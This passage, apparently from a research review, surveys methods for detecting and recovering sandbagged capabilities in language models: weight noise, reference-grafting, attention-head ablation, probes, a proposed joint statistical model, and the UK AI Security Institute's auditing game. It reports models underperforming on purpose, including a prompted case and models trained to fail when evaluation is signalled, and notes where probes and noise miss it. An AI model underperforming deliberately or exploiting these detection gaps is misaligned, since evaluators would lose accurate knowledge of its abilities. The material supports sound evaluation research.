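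The bias grows with the number of runs and is larger on short tests. In further experiments, the best score was still rising after 100 random draws, and it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects recovered ability. An evaluator could avoid the bias by choosing the best noisy version on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. Tice and colleagues argue that the gains are distinctive enough to detect sandbagging without a comparison model. That seems right for a ratio of 3, but a ratio near 1.2 is weak evidence of sandbagging unless benign models have had the same number of runs on the same questions.

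Selection probably doesn't explain their most realistic case. Mistral Large's prompt included a developer's note that a score above 5% in arithmetic would lead the developers to remove its knowledge of the subject. Nobody told the model to underperform, and the prompt even asked for its best effort, but it solved only two-thirds of 30 GSM8K problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive. If noise had merely given each answer a fresh two-thirds chance of being right, the probability of even one perfect score in 500 attempts would be about 0.3%. However, the underperformance disappeared when the researchers deleted a phrase about monitoring from the prompt, so a persistent evaluator might have recovered the score by rewording the prompt.

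### Setting a coordinate to its honest value

Reference-grafting is a more targeted intervention. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, replace an activation's coordinate along the underperformance direction with its average value in the honest condition, t*:

h → h − (h·v)v + t*v.

The second term removes the activation's own coordinate and the third inserts the honest one. Everything else in the activation stays the same.

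To fit the graft for a password-locked model, the researchers record activations on about 40 questions with and without the password, and compute v and t* at each layer. A search then picks five layers where grafting brings the locked model's answer probabilities closest to its honest ones. They measure success on new questions as the share of the accuracy gap that the graft closes,

R = (grafted accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy).

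The table shows R on ARC for four of the eleven models, and the range over all eleven.

| Model | Grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting the coordinate to 0 | Weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |
| All eleven | 94–101% | 90–103% | 6–101% | 0–3% |

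Grafting along a random direction recovered at most 1%. The actual graft did not harm the models when the password was present. Over-elicitation is unlikely, because the graft inserts the same value for every question and so can't supply the answers.

The graft has little effect on accuracy until the coordinate nears a threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average coordinate was −28 without the password and 68 with it. As Le and colleagues moved the coordinate from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply around 61% of the way, at a coordinate of about 31. Setting the coordinate to 0 covers only 29% of the distance, which explains why it recovered so little. An evaluator who steers too weakly may therefore see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the model has no hidden ability.

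These locks were probably easier to open than a lock that imitates a weaker model. The reported gaps of 0.77 to 0.98 mean that accuracy without the password was at most 23%, and at most 2% in one case, on questions where guessing gives 25%, although Le and colleagues describe it as near chance. A score as low as 2% implies that the model still identifies the correct answers internally, whereas a model that imitates a weaker one may never compute them.

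The researchers' code-writing locks are a better test in this respect, because the locked model imitated a much weaker model. Grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised in code. On Qwen3-4B, a general model, it recovered only 39% and lowered the model's score when given the password by 22 percentage points.

### Why the layer matters

A graft that works at one layer can fail at another. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) explains this with a simple account in which a locked model's early layers write a signal to underperform onto the direction v, and a later layer reads the signal and determines the answer. A graft can fail because it comes too early, and later layers write the signal again, or because it comes too late, when the wrong answer is already stored in the rest of the activation.

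The researchers tested this on three models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Grafting at a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. In one Llama-3-8B run, any layer from 11 to 19 worked. The layer with the strongest underperformance signal correlated at 0.84 with the layer where grafting worked best, so an evaluator can roughly predict where to intervene. Grafting at every layer can be less effective. In experiments by Le and colleagues on a locked Llama-3-8B, it recovered only 45%, while grafting at five well-chosen layers recovered 100%.

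The account does not hold for circuit-broken models. Circuit-breaking is additional training that makes a locked model scramble its activations across many layers whenever the password is absent, so later layers undo any fixed edit. Tan and colleagues found median recoveries of 1% to 5% on these models. Le and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction that closely reproduced the honest activations, but it recovered no more than 2%.

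They found a further problem with a circuit-broken model that other researchers had released. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when scoring used only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, its text was often incoherent, and the recovery with coherent text was only 35%. An evaluator who intervenes on activations should therefore read some full answers as well as count correct letters.

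Tan and colleagues did restore full performance on circuit-broken models by another method. They stored what the model's attention computes from the password and inserted it into runs without the password. They prove that this is equivalent to including the password in the prompt, so full recovery is expected. Inserting what it computes from a wrong password in the same format worked just as well. By the same equivalence, typing that wrong password should also have unlocked the models, so this finding reflects the fact that the models can be unlocked without the exact password.

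### The need for an honest reference

An evaluator who knows the password can test the model with it and doesn't need a graft. Grafting is useful when honest behaviour is available only on a few examples or on a different subject. Two pairs of honest and underperforming activations recovered 97% of the gap, and five recovered all of it. A direction fitted on school science also restored performance on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. An evaluator could therefore collect honest examples on a harmless subject and use them to test the model on a dangerous one.

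The direction transfers poorly between ways of inducing underperformance. When Le and colleagues fitted it on models prompted to underperform and applied it to fine-tuned locks, it recovered about 0% of the gap. The reverse worked only partially. The same coordinate can also be used to detect underperformance. It separated honest from underperforming runs almost perfectly on a new subject, but did no better than chance on a different kind of lock.

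This is a serious obstacle for an evaluator who suspects an ordinary model of sandbagging. The evaluator could tell the model to underperform and compare its honest and dishonest answers, but this would probably give the wrong direction. The evaluator could also compare harmless questions, which the model may answer honestly, with dangerous ones that it may be failing on purpose, but this would mix the effect of the questions' subject with that of the underperformance. Le and colleagues recovered about 28% of the gap on WMDP without any honest reference from the password.

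Correct answers can replace the honest reference. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) start with 40 multiple-choice questions whose answers the evaluator knows. For each question, they set a target in which the correct letter is about 150 times as probable as the most probable wrong letter. They then look for a single vector that moves the model towards all 40 targets when added to the activations at one layer. At each step, they calculate how the answer scores respond to small shifts in the activations, and move only along the five directions with the strongest effect. The remaining directions would help the model hit the 40 targets exactly, but they seem specific to those questions. Ignoring them gave better results on new questions in 16 of 18 comparisons.

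On six locked models, this method raised average accuracy on new ARC questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% in the honest condition. It closed 92% of the accuracy gap between the locked and honest conditions, but the remaining gap is roughly 0.7 logits when calculated from the averages. That would still matter if the evaluator used the recovered score as evidence of ability.

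The vector is fitted using correct answers, so it could in principle add to the model's ability. It has much less capacity to do so than the fine-tuned adapter, with 3,584 parameters on Qwen2.5-7B compared with the adapter's 10.1 million. Applying the same procedure to a benign model of low ability would help test for this effect.

The fitted vectors were nearly at right angles to the honest directions, with a median cosine of 0.05, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. They also recovered performance in two fine-tuned models on which the honest direction had failed. Very different changes can therefore recover the same performance. A successful intervention shows that the model had the ability, but doesn't identify the mechanism that suppressed it.

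### Switching off attention heads

Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in the text. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looked for heads whose behaviour changes when a model underperforms. The researchers recorded every head's output on 400 MMLU questions under an honest prompt and a sandbagging prompt. They treated the 25% of head pairs whose outputs varied together most strongly as connected, and grouped the heads into communities with many internal connections.

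Under the sandbagging prompt, heads had fewer connections within their own community. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head had within-community connections to 5.9% of all other heads, down from 7.0%. The share fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four grouping methods, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points. Prompts that asked for random answers or refusals, which the researchers tried on two models, had similarly small effects.

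The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections by setting their output to zero at the last position of the prompt. This raised MMLU accuracy from 24% to 53% for the sandbagging Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% for Qwen3-32B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed either model's accuracy. Accuracy under the honest prompt fell by no more than 1.25 points on any of the four models, which suggests that the selected heads contribute little to ordinary performance.

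Choosing the heads also requires an honest condition. For password-locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues created a substitute without the password by prefilling the answer, starting the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to the correct answer. This is a practical way around the reference problem, but it works only if the prefill recovers some of the lost performance, and an evaluator who has found such a prefill already has a better elicitation condition.

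### Conflicting results on password-locked models

Researchers disagree about which interventions work on password-locked models. According to Le and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning recovers hidden performance but adding a steering vector does not. The table compares that finding with later results.

| Intervention | Study | Result on password-locked models |
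|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector to activations | Hofstätter and colleagues | Failed |
| Grafting | Le and colleagues | 94–101% of the gap on eleven models of their own; 99%, 94% and 44% on three models released by Hofstätter and colleagues |
| Weight noise | Tice and colleagues | Improvement ratios of 5.00 and 3.12 |
| Weight noise | Le and colleagues | 0–3% of the gap |
| Weight noise | Niyigaba and colleagues | 15.6% and 15.5% accuracy |
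| Fine-tuning | Le and colleagues | 90–103% of the gap |
| Fine-tuning | Niyigaba and colleagues | 18–39% accuracy |

The disagreement about steering is mostly resolved. Grafting almost completely unlocked two of the released models, so the earlier failure was not a general limit on steering. Le and colleagues attribute this to setting the coordinate instead of adding to it, and to choosing better layers. The size of the change may matter just as much. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 96 units along v would move the average activation to the same honest value as the graft, well past the threshold. Grafting was less effective on the third released model, a version of Gemma-2-9B, which recovered only 44%.

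The results on noise conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. A model that improves from 5% to 15.6% has an improvement ratio of 3.1, but if it would score 60% with the password, it has recovered only about a fifth of the gap. Tice and colleagues also reported the best noisy version, while Niyigaba and colleagues averaged over five trials. The locks differed as well, and noise may disrupt a lock in one model but not in another. On this evidence, noise can sometimes reveal that a locked model is underperforming, but it does not reliably measure the model's ability.

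Fine-tuning probably did badly in the attention-head study because the models saw so few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred on MMLU. The method Niyigaba and colleagues proposed, which trains a small number of parameters on the selected heads, reached 52% on both locked models. But prefilling alone scored 57% and 50%, and putting five solved examples in the prompt scored 58% and 51%. An evaluator should try these simple prompting methods before altering the model's internals.

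Prompting was less dependable on the circuit-broken versions of the same two models. With prefilling, one model scored 61% and the other 25%. With five solved examples, they scored 27% and 28%. No method worked best in every case, so an evaluator should try several.

### Knowledge that a model encodes but does not express

A model can also fail to express what it knows when nothing is making it underperform. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this with about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher.

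External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to write an answer or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external method.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to that of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Scoring by the probability of "True" did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

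The probe did better than every external method for all three models and all four types of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who relied on repeated sampling to find the model's best performance would have missed this knowledge.

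The probe could add knowledge of its own. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate facts, so it can't have learned the answers to the test questions, but it may have learned which kinds of answers tend to be correct. Ranking answers to the same question reduces this concern, because an answer has to score higher than plausible alternatives of the same type. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used one wording of each question, so a better prompt might have extracted more.

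Whether hidden knowledge counts as an elicitation loss depends on the best condition the evaluator has specified. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, or by about 0.14 logits. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%, but it also changed the test from recall to recognition. Nobody had told these models to underperform, so finding more knowledge with a probe than a model's answers express is not by itself evidence of sandbagging.

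## Using intervention results as further indicators of ability

To estimate how much ability an intervention has revealed, an evaluator has to combine the language model's results with and without the intervention in one statistical model. This matters most when under-elicitation lowers performance by the same amount on every item, because person-fit statistics miss most of these cases, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

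An indicator is any observed measurement that depends on the unobserved ability. Benchmark scores are the usual indicators, and Kearns argues that several imperfect ones together can measure a capability better than any one of them. An intervention result could serve as another indicator if it meets four requirements. The result must rise with ability, so that among models with the same loss the more able ones score higher. The intervention must affect different models alike, because the evaluator measures its side effects on some models and assumes the same side effects in another. The intervention must not supply knowledge itself. The result must also fail for different reasons than ordinary answers do, since a measurement that fails whenever they do adds little information.

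### How noise, grafting and probes measure up

Noise does badly on most of these requirements. It can substantially improve an honest model, contrary to what Tice and colleagues expected. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of randomly perturbed copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small training set, and had them vote on new questions. This substantially improved OLMo3-7B Base, whose training data and recipe are public, so outsiders can check that nobody trained it to underperform. Voting explains part of the gain, but the best single copy also beat the original.

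Gains from noise also grow with a model's size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the share of random perturbations that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. A large gain may therefore reflect only the model's size. Noise can also improve performance without changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) added fixed random numbers to the scores that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gave each possible next token, which raised the accuracy of an ensemble on a mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3% (a gain of 0.92 logits), although the model was not known to be sandbagging.

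The effect of noise also varies among underperforming models. When Niyigaba and colleagues added noise to four models prompted to sandbag, the change in MMLU accuracy ranged from −1.35 to +29.20 points. Training a few parameters on selected attention heads raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that got worse with noise, by 16.45 points, so it did have performance to recover.

Grafting is a better candidate, because it can hardly supply the answers and it recovered nearly the whole gap on average across eleven locked models. But its results vary. Le and colleagues also locked a 14-billion-parameter model five times, changing only the random seed, and grafting recovered 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101% of the gap. They attribute the failures to the automatic search for layers. When they applied the direction from one locked model to another that they had trained separately, they recovered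 48% to 76% of the gap.

It is unclear whether grafted scores rise with ability. Most of the locked multiple-choice models scored near the maximum with the password, so there is little variation in ability to test this on. Grafted and ordinary answers also share many causes of failure, such as a wrong answer key or a missing tool.

A probe that ranks correct answers above wrong ones, as in the hidden-knowledge experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, is an indicator of ability, although it may learn something from its own training labels. It can succeed even when a refusal or bad formatting spoils the written answer. A probe that reads the coordinate along an underperformance direction indicates the performance loss instead of ability. On a different kind of lock, this probe ranked an underperforming run above an honest one in 42% of pairs on average, but the figure ranged from 0% to 100% depending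 on the random seed, so an evaluator couldn't rely on even the sign of its relationship to the loss.

It is hardest to tell whether an intervention has added knowledge when it uses vectors trained on correct answers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer for each of 17 tasks. Average accuracy across 18 models rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as it did with a common form of fine-tuning. They conclude that the models already had the capacity, because the same vector works on questions it was not trained on. But similar vectors also taught the models an arbitrary letter cipher and a made-up table of words, with 83% success on held-out prompts, and the models can't have known either beforehand. A gain on new questions is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model already had the ability.

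### A joint model

The model can be built up from the one-parameter model, in which the logit of success is θ_m − b_j for language model m and item j. Under-elicitation in condition c subtracts a loss s_mc. Some items may be more exposed to the cause of the loss than others, so the loss is multiplied by an exposure d_j. An intervention can also help or harm models that are hiding nothing, which adds a term g_c:

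logit P = θ_m − b_j − s_mc d_j − g_c.

g_c is positive if the intervention generally harms performance and negative if it generally helps. The evaluator estimates g_c by running the same intervention on benign models, which are known not to be hiding performance.

This equation is a proposal, since no published statistical model appears to combine ordinary answers with the results of interventions on a language model's internals in this way, although several contain parts of it. Bulut gives the language model, the scaffold and their pairing separate terms, and tests whether a scaffold helps every model equally. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also splits an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part. The model parts correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from runs in a single scaffold, but this was an easy test because the average model had run in only about three scaffolds.

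Takayama and Shimizu's joint calibration combines answer probabilities with right-or-wrong answers and in effect sets s and g to zero for both. For the 22 models with both kinds of data, the differences that scoring did not explain varied in size and even direction across models and subjects. Adding the right-or-wrong answers also made these models' ability estimates less precise than estimates from the probabilities alone, so an extra indicator can make an estimate worse.

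*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses a simpler alternative, treating each pairing of a model with a condition as a separate test-taker. This requires no assumption about how conditions are related, but it gives the evaluator two ability estimates without explaining why they differ.

### Which constraints identify it

Several different sets of values fit the same answers equally well until the evaluator adds constraints.

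| Change that leaves the predicted answers the same | Constraint that rules it out | Basis for the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every ability and every difficulty | Fix the difficulties | Earlier calibration |
| Double every exposure and halve every loss | Set d = 1 for exposed items and 0 for the rest | Content or format of the items |
| Move part of g_c into every model's loss, if all items are exposed | Set g = 0 in the ordinary condition and s = 0 for benign models | Knowledge of how the benign models were trained |
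| Add a constant to one model's ability and to its loss in every condition, if all items are exposed | Set s = 0 in one condition | A condition known to be free of loss |

The last constraint is the hardest to justify. Suppose all items have difficulty 0 and exposure 1, and the evaluator tests a suspect model with and without an intervention whose g is known. The evaluator then has two scores but three unknowns: the ability and the loss in each condition. Unless one condition is loss-free, the scores determine only the difference between the two losses.

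### From 40% to 70%

Suppose the intervention raises the suspect model's score from 40% to 70%. The logits of these scores are −0.41 and 0.85, so the rise is 1.25 logits. The loss before the intervention exceeds the loss after it by this rise plus g. If an intervention can push a model's performance above its ability only through g, the remaining loss is at least 0, and the original loss is at least 1.25 + g.

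| Effect on benign models | g | Minimum loss | Minimum ability | Minimum score without loss or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.2 logits | 0.2 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 74% |
| None | 0 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Gives 0.3 logits | −0.3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Gives 0.59 logits | −0.59 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 56% |

The last row uses the average gain from the vectors that Gröger and colleagues trained, roughly converted to logits. If an ordinary model gains that much, that gain would account for about half of the suspect model's improvement.

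An evaluator can turn a minimum for the model's ability into an estimate by adding items that the performance loss doesn't affect. For example, if the model underperforms only on dangerous subjects, the evaluator can add harmless items that measure the same ability.

| | Harmless items (d = 0) | Dangerous items (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary condition | 74% | 40% |
| With the intervention | 70% | 70% |

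The top left score gives an ability of 1.05. The drop to 70% on harmless items gives g = 0.20 for the suspect model itself, and the evaluator can compare this value with the one from benign models. The dangerous items give a loss of 1.45 in the ordinary condition and 0 with the intervention. If the model had solved only 60% of the dangerous items with the intervention, a loss of 0.44 would have remained. As with any anchor, these estimates depend on the harmless items measuring the same ability as the dangerous ones.

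Benign models can also have elicitation losses. In one GSM8K experiment by Gan and Isola, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from fixing the answer format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong. If g includes gains from format repair, subtracting it removes part of the loss that the evaluator wants to measure. The remainder is the suspect model's loss beyond that of benign models, which is the right quantity for detecting sandbagging but understates the total loss.

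The value of g is uncertain as well. Suppose ten benign models lose 0.2 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across models. The average has a standard error of only 0.13, but the suspect model could differ from the average as much as any benign model does. With 100 questions per condition, the rise of 1.25 logits has a standard error of about 0.30 if all answers are independent. Together, these uncertainties give a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.5 logits for the minimum loss of 1.45. More questions would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of its width comes from differences between models. Switching off attention heads may be more favourable, because the largest fall in honest accuracy that Niyigaba and colleagues found was 1.25 percentage points, which is only about 0.08 logits for a model that scores 80%.

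### Repeated answers to the same item

Both scores come from the same questions, so the answers aren't independent. A model that knows the subject of a question tends to solve it in both conditions. Suppose the scores on 100 questions are 40% and 70%. If the answers were independent, about 42 questions would change from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. If only 33 improve and 3 get worse, the scores are the same, but the answers to a question correlate at 0.4 between conditions.

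Answers to the same question in different conditions are correlated, which makes the estimated change between conditions more precise and the ability estimate less precise. With a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the change falls from 0.30 to 0.23 logits, because each question serves as its own comparison. But if the evaluator asks the same 100 questions in five conditions, the 500 answers contain only as much information about ability as about 192 independent ones, or 500/(1 + 4 × 0.4).

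The size of the estimated change also depends on the method. The formula for paired answers gives ln(33/3) = 2.40 logits, whereas comparing the overall scores gives 1.25. The 2.40 describes the change on an individual question, and the 1.25 describes the change in the overall score. If the paired answers were independent, both methods would give 1.25. The evaluator should therefore use the same method to measure g and the suspect model's gain.

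One remedy is to add a term, shared by all conditions, for what model m happens to know about item j. Another is to keep all answers to an item together when calculating standard errors, as Takayama and Shimizu do for abilities. Neither remedy accounts for dependence between different items. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six statistical structures on the results of more than 4,000 leaderboard models and found that some items remained related under all six.

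### When the response has a threshold

Grafting doesn't remove the loss in proportion to its strength. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, most of the rise in accuracy took place within a third of the distance, around the threshold at 61%. An evaluator who wants one formula to link several strengths of grafting would therefore need something other than the simplest, linear one, in which half strength removes half the loss.

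On a smooth curve of that shape, going halfway recovers about 18% of the accuracy gap, and going 80% of the way recovers about 93%. An evaluator who assumed a linear response would estimate that going all the way recovers 36% of the gap based on the first result, and 116% based on the second.

A threshold also makes models hard to compare. Suppose two models have the same ability and loss, but one has its threshold at 50% of the distance and the other at 70%. A graft that goes 60% of the way would recover about 80% of the gap in the first and 20% in the second. A linear indicator would attribute this difference to ability or loss, although it comes entirely from the lock.

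An intervention can also fail because it is too strong. When Gröger and colleagues trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, the vectors kept at least 90% of their effect only between 0.80 and 1.34 times the trained strength. It is safer to try a range of strengths on some of the questions, find where the score levels off, and use that strength on the remaining questions. Only the score on those remaining questions then goes into the joint model.

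### Separating ability from method

The joint model assumes that interventions and ordinary answers measure the same ability. The multitrait–multimethod design, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, can test this assumption. It measures each of several traits (here, abilities) by each of several methods, then compares how the measurements correlate across test-takers.

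An evaluator could measure biology and programming ability in many language models, using both ordinary and grafted answers. Suppose ability explains 50% of the variation in each score, the method 30% and chance 20%. Suppose also that the two abilities correlate at 0.4 and that the effects of the two methods are unrelated.

| Scores compared | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different methods | 0.5 | 0.50 |
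| Different abilities, same method | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Different abilities, different methods | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

Biology and programming scores correlate at 0.50 when the method is the same and 0.20 when it differs, so the method accounts for 0.30. If the method had no effect, the 0.50 correlation would also be 0.20. In the joint model, the 0.30 difference is the part of the performance loss that varies between models, because a model that loses a lot under ordinary prompts does badly in both subjects.

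Benchmarks seem to have large method effects. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested whether two benchmarks rank models more similarly when they share a concept (such as reasoning or refusal) or a scoring format. On a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, format predicted similarity more strongly than concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether another language model did the scoring, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and concept no longer predicted greater similarity. But existing benchmarks don't test every concept in every format, so these figures can't fully separate the two effects.

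*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes the full design for language models and gives the example of a model that understands Bengali idioms when asked in English but not when asked in Bengali. It concludes that the apparent capability was an artifact of English. It is equally plausible that the model understands the idioms and the Bengali prompt under-elicits that ability. The correlations show that the method affects scores, but not which method measures ability more accurately. They also don't reveal a performance loss that is the same for all models, and a model that loses performance under every method appears to have low ability.

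Large models do better on nearly everything, so two indicators can correlate across models of different sizes even if neither measures the intended ability. Kearns warns that the factors extracted from benchmark scores are often proxies for size. The evaluator should therefore compare models of similar size or include size in the analysis. Restricting the comparison to similar sizes leaves fewer models, and even with 40, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.70.

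## Testing a corrected estimate on models whose true ability is known

A corrected estimate depends on assumptions that an evaluator can't confirm from the suspect model's answers, such as which items are sound or how much an intervention helps an ordinary model. But the evaluator can apply the same method to test-takers of known ability and measure its error. A sensible order is to start with simulated answers, which are easy to produce, then move to password-locked models, and finally to benign models that should need no correction.

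### Simulated answers

The evaluator chooses abilities, item difficulties and losses, generates answers from the item response model, and runs the whole method on them. The run has to include any step that picks anchors or flags items, because mistakes in those steps carry over to the ability estimate.

Two measures summarise the results. Bias is the average difference between the estimated and the true ability. Interval coverage is the share of simulated tests in which the 95% interval contains the true ability, and it should be close to 95%. In the twenty-item example, where a model of ability 1 loses 2 logits on half of the items, the uncorrected estimate has a bias of about −1 and its interval contains the true ability in only 40% of tests. Dropping the ten affected items raises coverage to 93%. In most of the other 7% of tests, the model answers every remaining item correctly, so there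 is no finite estimate.

That simulation favours the correction, because it contains exactly the loss that the correction assumes. Simulating cases where the assumption is wrong is more informative. If the ten supposedly sound items also lose 0.5 logits each, dropping the others leaves a bias of about −0.5 logits. Coverage falls only to 86%, because ten items give a wide interval. With 100 such items, coverage would fall to about a third, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value.

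### Password-locked models

Simulated performance losses may not resemble real ones, so the evaluator next tests the correction on real models. The evaluator trains a model to underperform on only some items, such as those on one subject, unless the prompt contains a password. The correction method estimates the model's ability using only its answers without the password, and the evaluator compares this estimate with one based on its answers with the password.

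Each step should also use different questions. Otherwise, a method might succeed only on questions already used in an earlier step. Greenblatt and colleagues used 10% of each task's problems to train the weaker model, 40% to train the lock, 30% to try to undo it and 20% for the final scores.

The share of the gap recovered can be defined on the ability scale as

R = (θ corrected − θ locked) / (θ with password − θ locked).

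R is 1 for a perfect correction and above 1 if the correction goes too far. The ability measured with the password is also an estimate, so the coverage check has to allow for its error. If the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.30 and the estimate with the password has one of 0.25, their difference has a standard error of 0.39 when the errors are independent. The 95% interval for the difference should contain 0 for about 95% of the models.

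Checking coverage takes many models. If a method's intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time, a test on ten models still has an 11% chance of finding no misses. With 48 models, that chance would be almost zero. Tan and colleagues built 48 models from three base models, with one prompted version and 15 trained versions of each. The trained versions combined three kinds of lock with five random seeds. Versions that differ only in the seed are closely related, so the 48 models provide fewer than 48 independent tests.

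Some of the models should underperform when the prompt indicates an evaluation, rather than when a password is missing, because this is closer to the behaviour that worries evaluators. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that answered 85% of questions correctly in ordinary use but only 4% when the prompt indicated an evaluation. The test prompts used different wording from the training prompts to indicate this, so the model was not just reacting to a fixed phrase.

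### Benign models

A method that added 1 logit to every estimate would appear accurate on locked models that had lost 1 logit, but it would overestimate the ability of benign models, which have lost nothing. False correction is the amount by which a method raises a benign model's estimate. The evaluator should report the average and spread of false correction across benign models, as well as the share of these models that the method flags as having lost performance.

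The benign models should resemble the locked ones except for the lock, ideally with the same base models and a similar amount of training on ordinary data. Some of what looks like false correction on the benign models may still be real ability recovered, since they can be under-elicited too.

### The UK auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a blinded test of this kind, run with FAR.AI and Anthropic, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team supplied five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The table shows the probability the blue team gave that each model was sandbagging.

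| Model | Description | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the blue team had to give a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%. It got one model right in phase one (Oak) and two in phase two (Cedar and Maple).

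Cedar and Oak were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and their failures resembled those of a weaker model. Under the rules, a sandbagging model's password had to raise its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test, and benign models had to score within 5 points of the models they came from. The blue team could compare each suspect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be benign, but not with the other suspects.

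In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Its main evidence came from 16 system prompts, but benign models often improved as much with these prompts as sandbagging models did, even when the prompt was a psalm. In phase two, the team had 80 more hours and could also train the models.

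Five models are too few to measure the blue team's skill. Coin tosses would classify at most one model correctly 19% of the time and at most two half the time. The stated probabilities were probably exaggerated, since the scoring rule rewarded extreme values. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team classified four of five correctly, so the difficulty depended heavily on how hard the red team tried.

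The probes gave the best evidence in phase one, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on it. The team had trained them on each model's activations while the model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were higher than the reference model's on many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the password was present. Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. Double negatives also raised the probes' scores. Maple's scores looked high when the blue team compared them with a handful of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared with a larger comparison set.

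After the game, the researchers added noise to the weights of Cedar and Oak. The best noisy version scored on average 1.09 times the original accuracy where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they were not. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify sandbagging. The improvement correlated at 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the model it came from, regardless of whether the password was present. The improvement therefore seemed to depend on how much performance had been lost, whatever the cause, which makes adding noise a poor way to detect sandbagging but could make it useful for estimating ability. Part of the correlation may be an artifact, because an original score that is low by chance increases both the improvement and the measured shortfall.

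### Over-elicitation

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct demonstration. For each test, the blue team chose a question that the suspect consistently failed and Claude Opus 4 consistently solved, and trained the suspect on Claude's solution. The table gives the results for the two sandbagging models. It includes Oak's hacking challenges, which the researchers trained on only after the game because the blue team ran out of time.

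| Model and test | No password | With password | After training | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% | 113% |
| Cedar, coding | 44% | 48% | 53% | 225% |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 59% | 104% |
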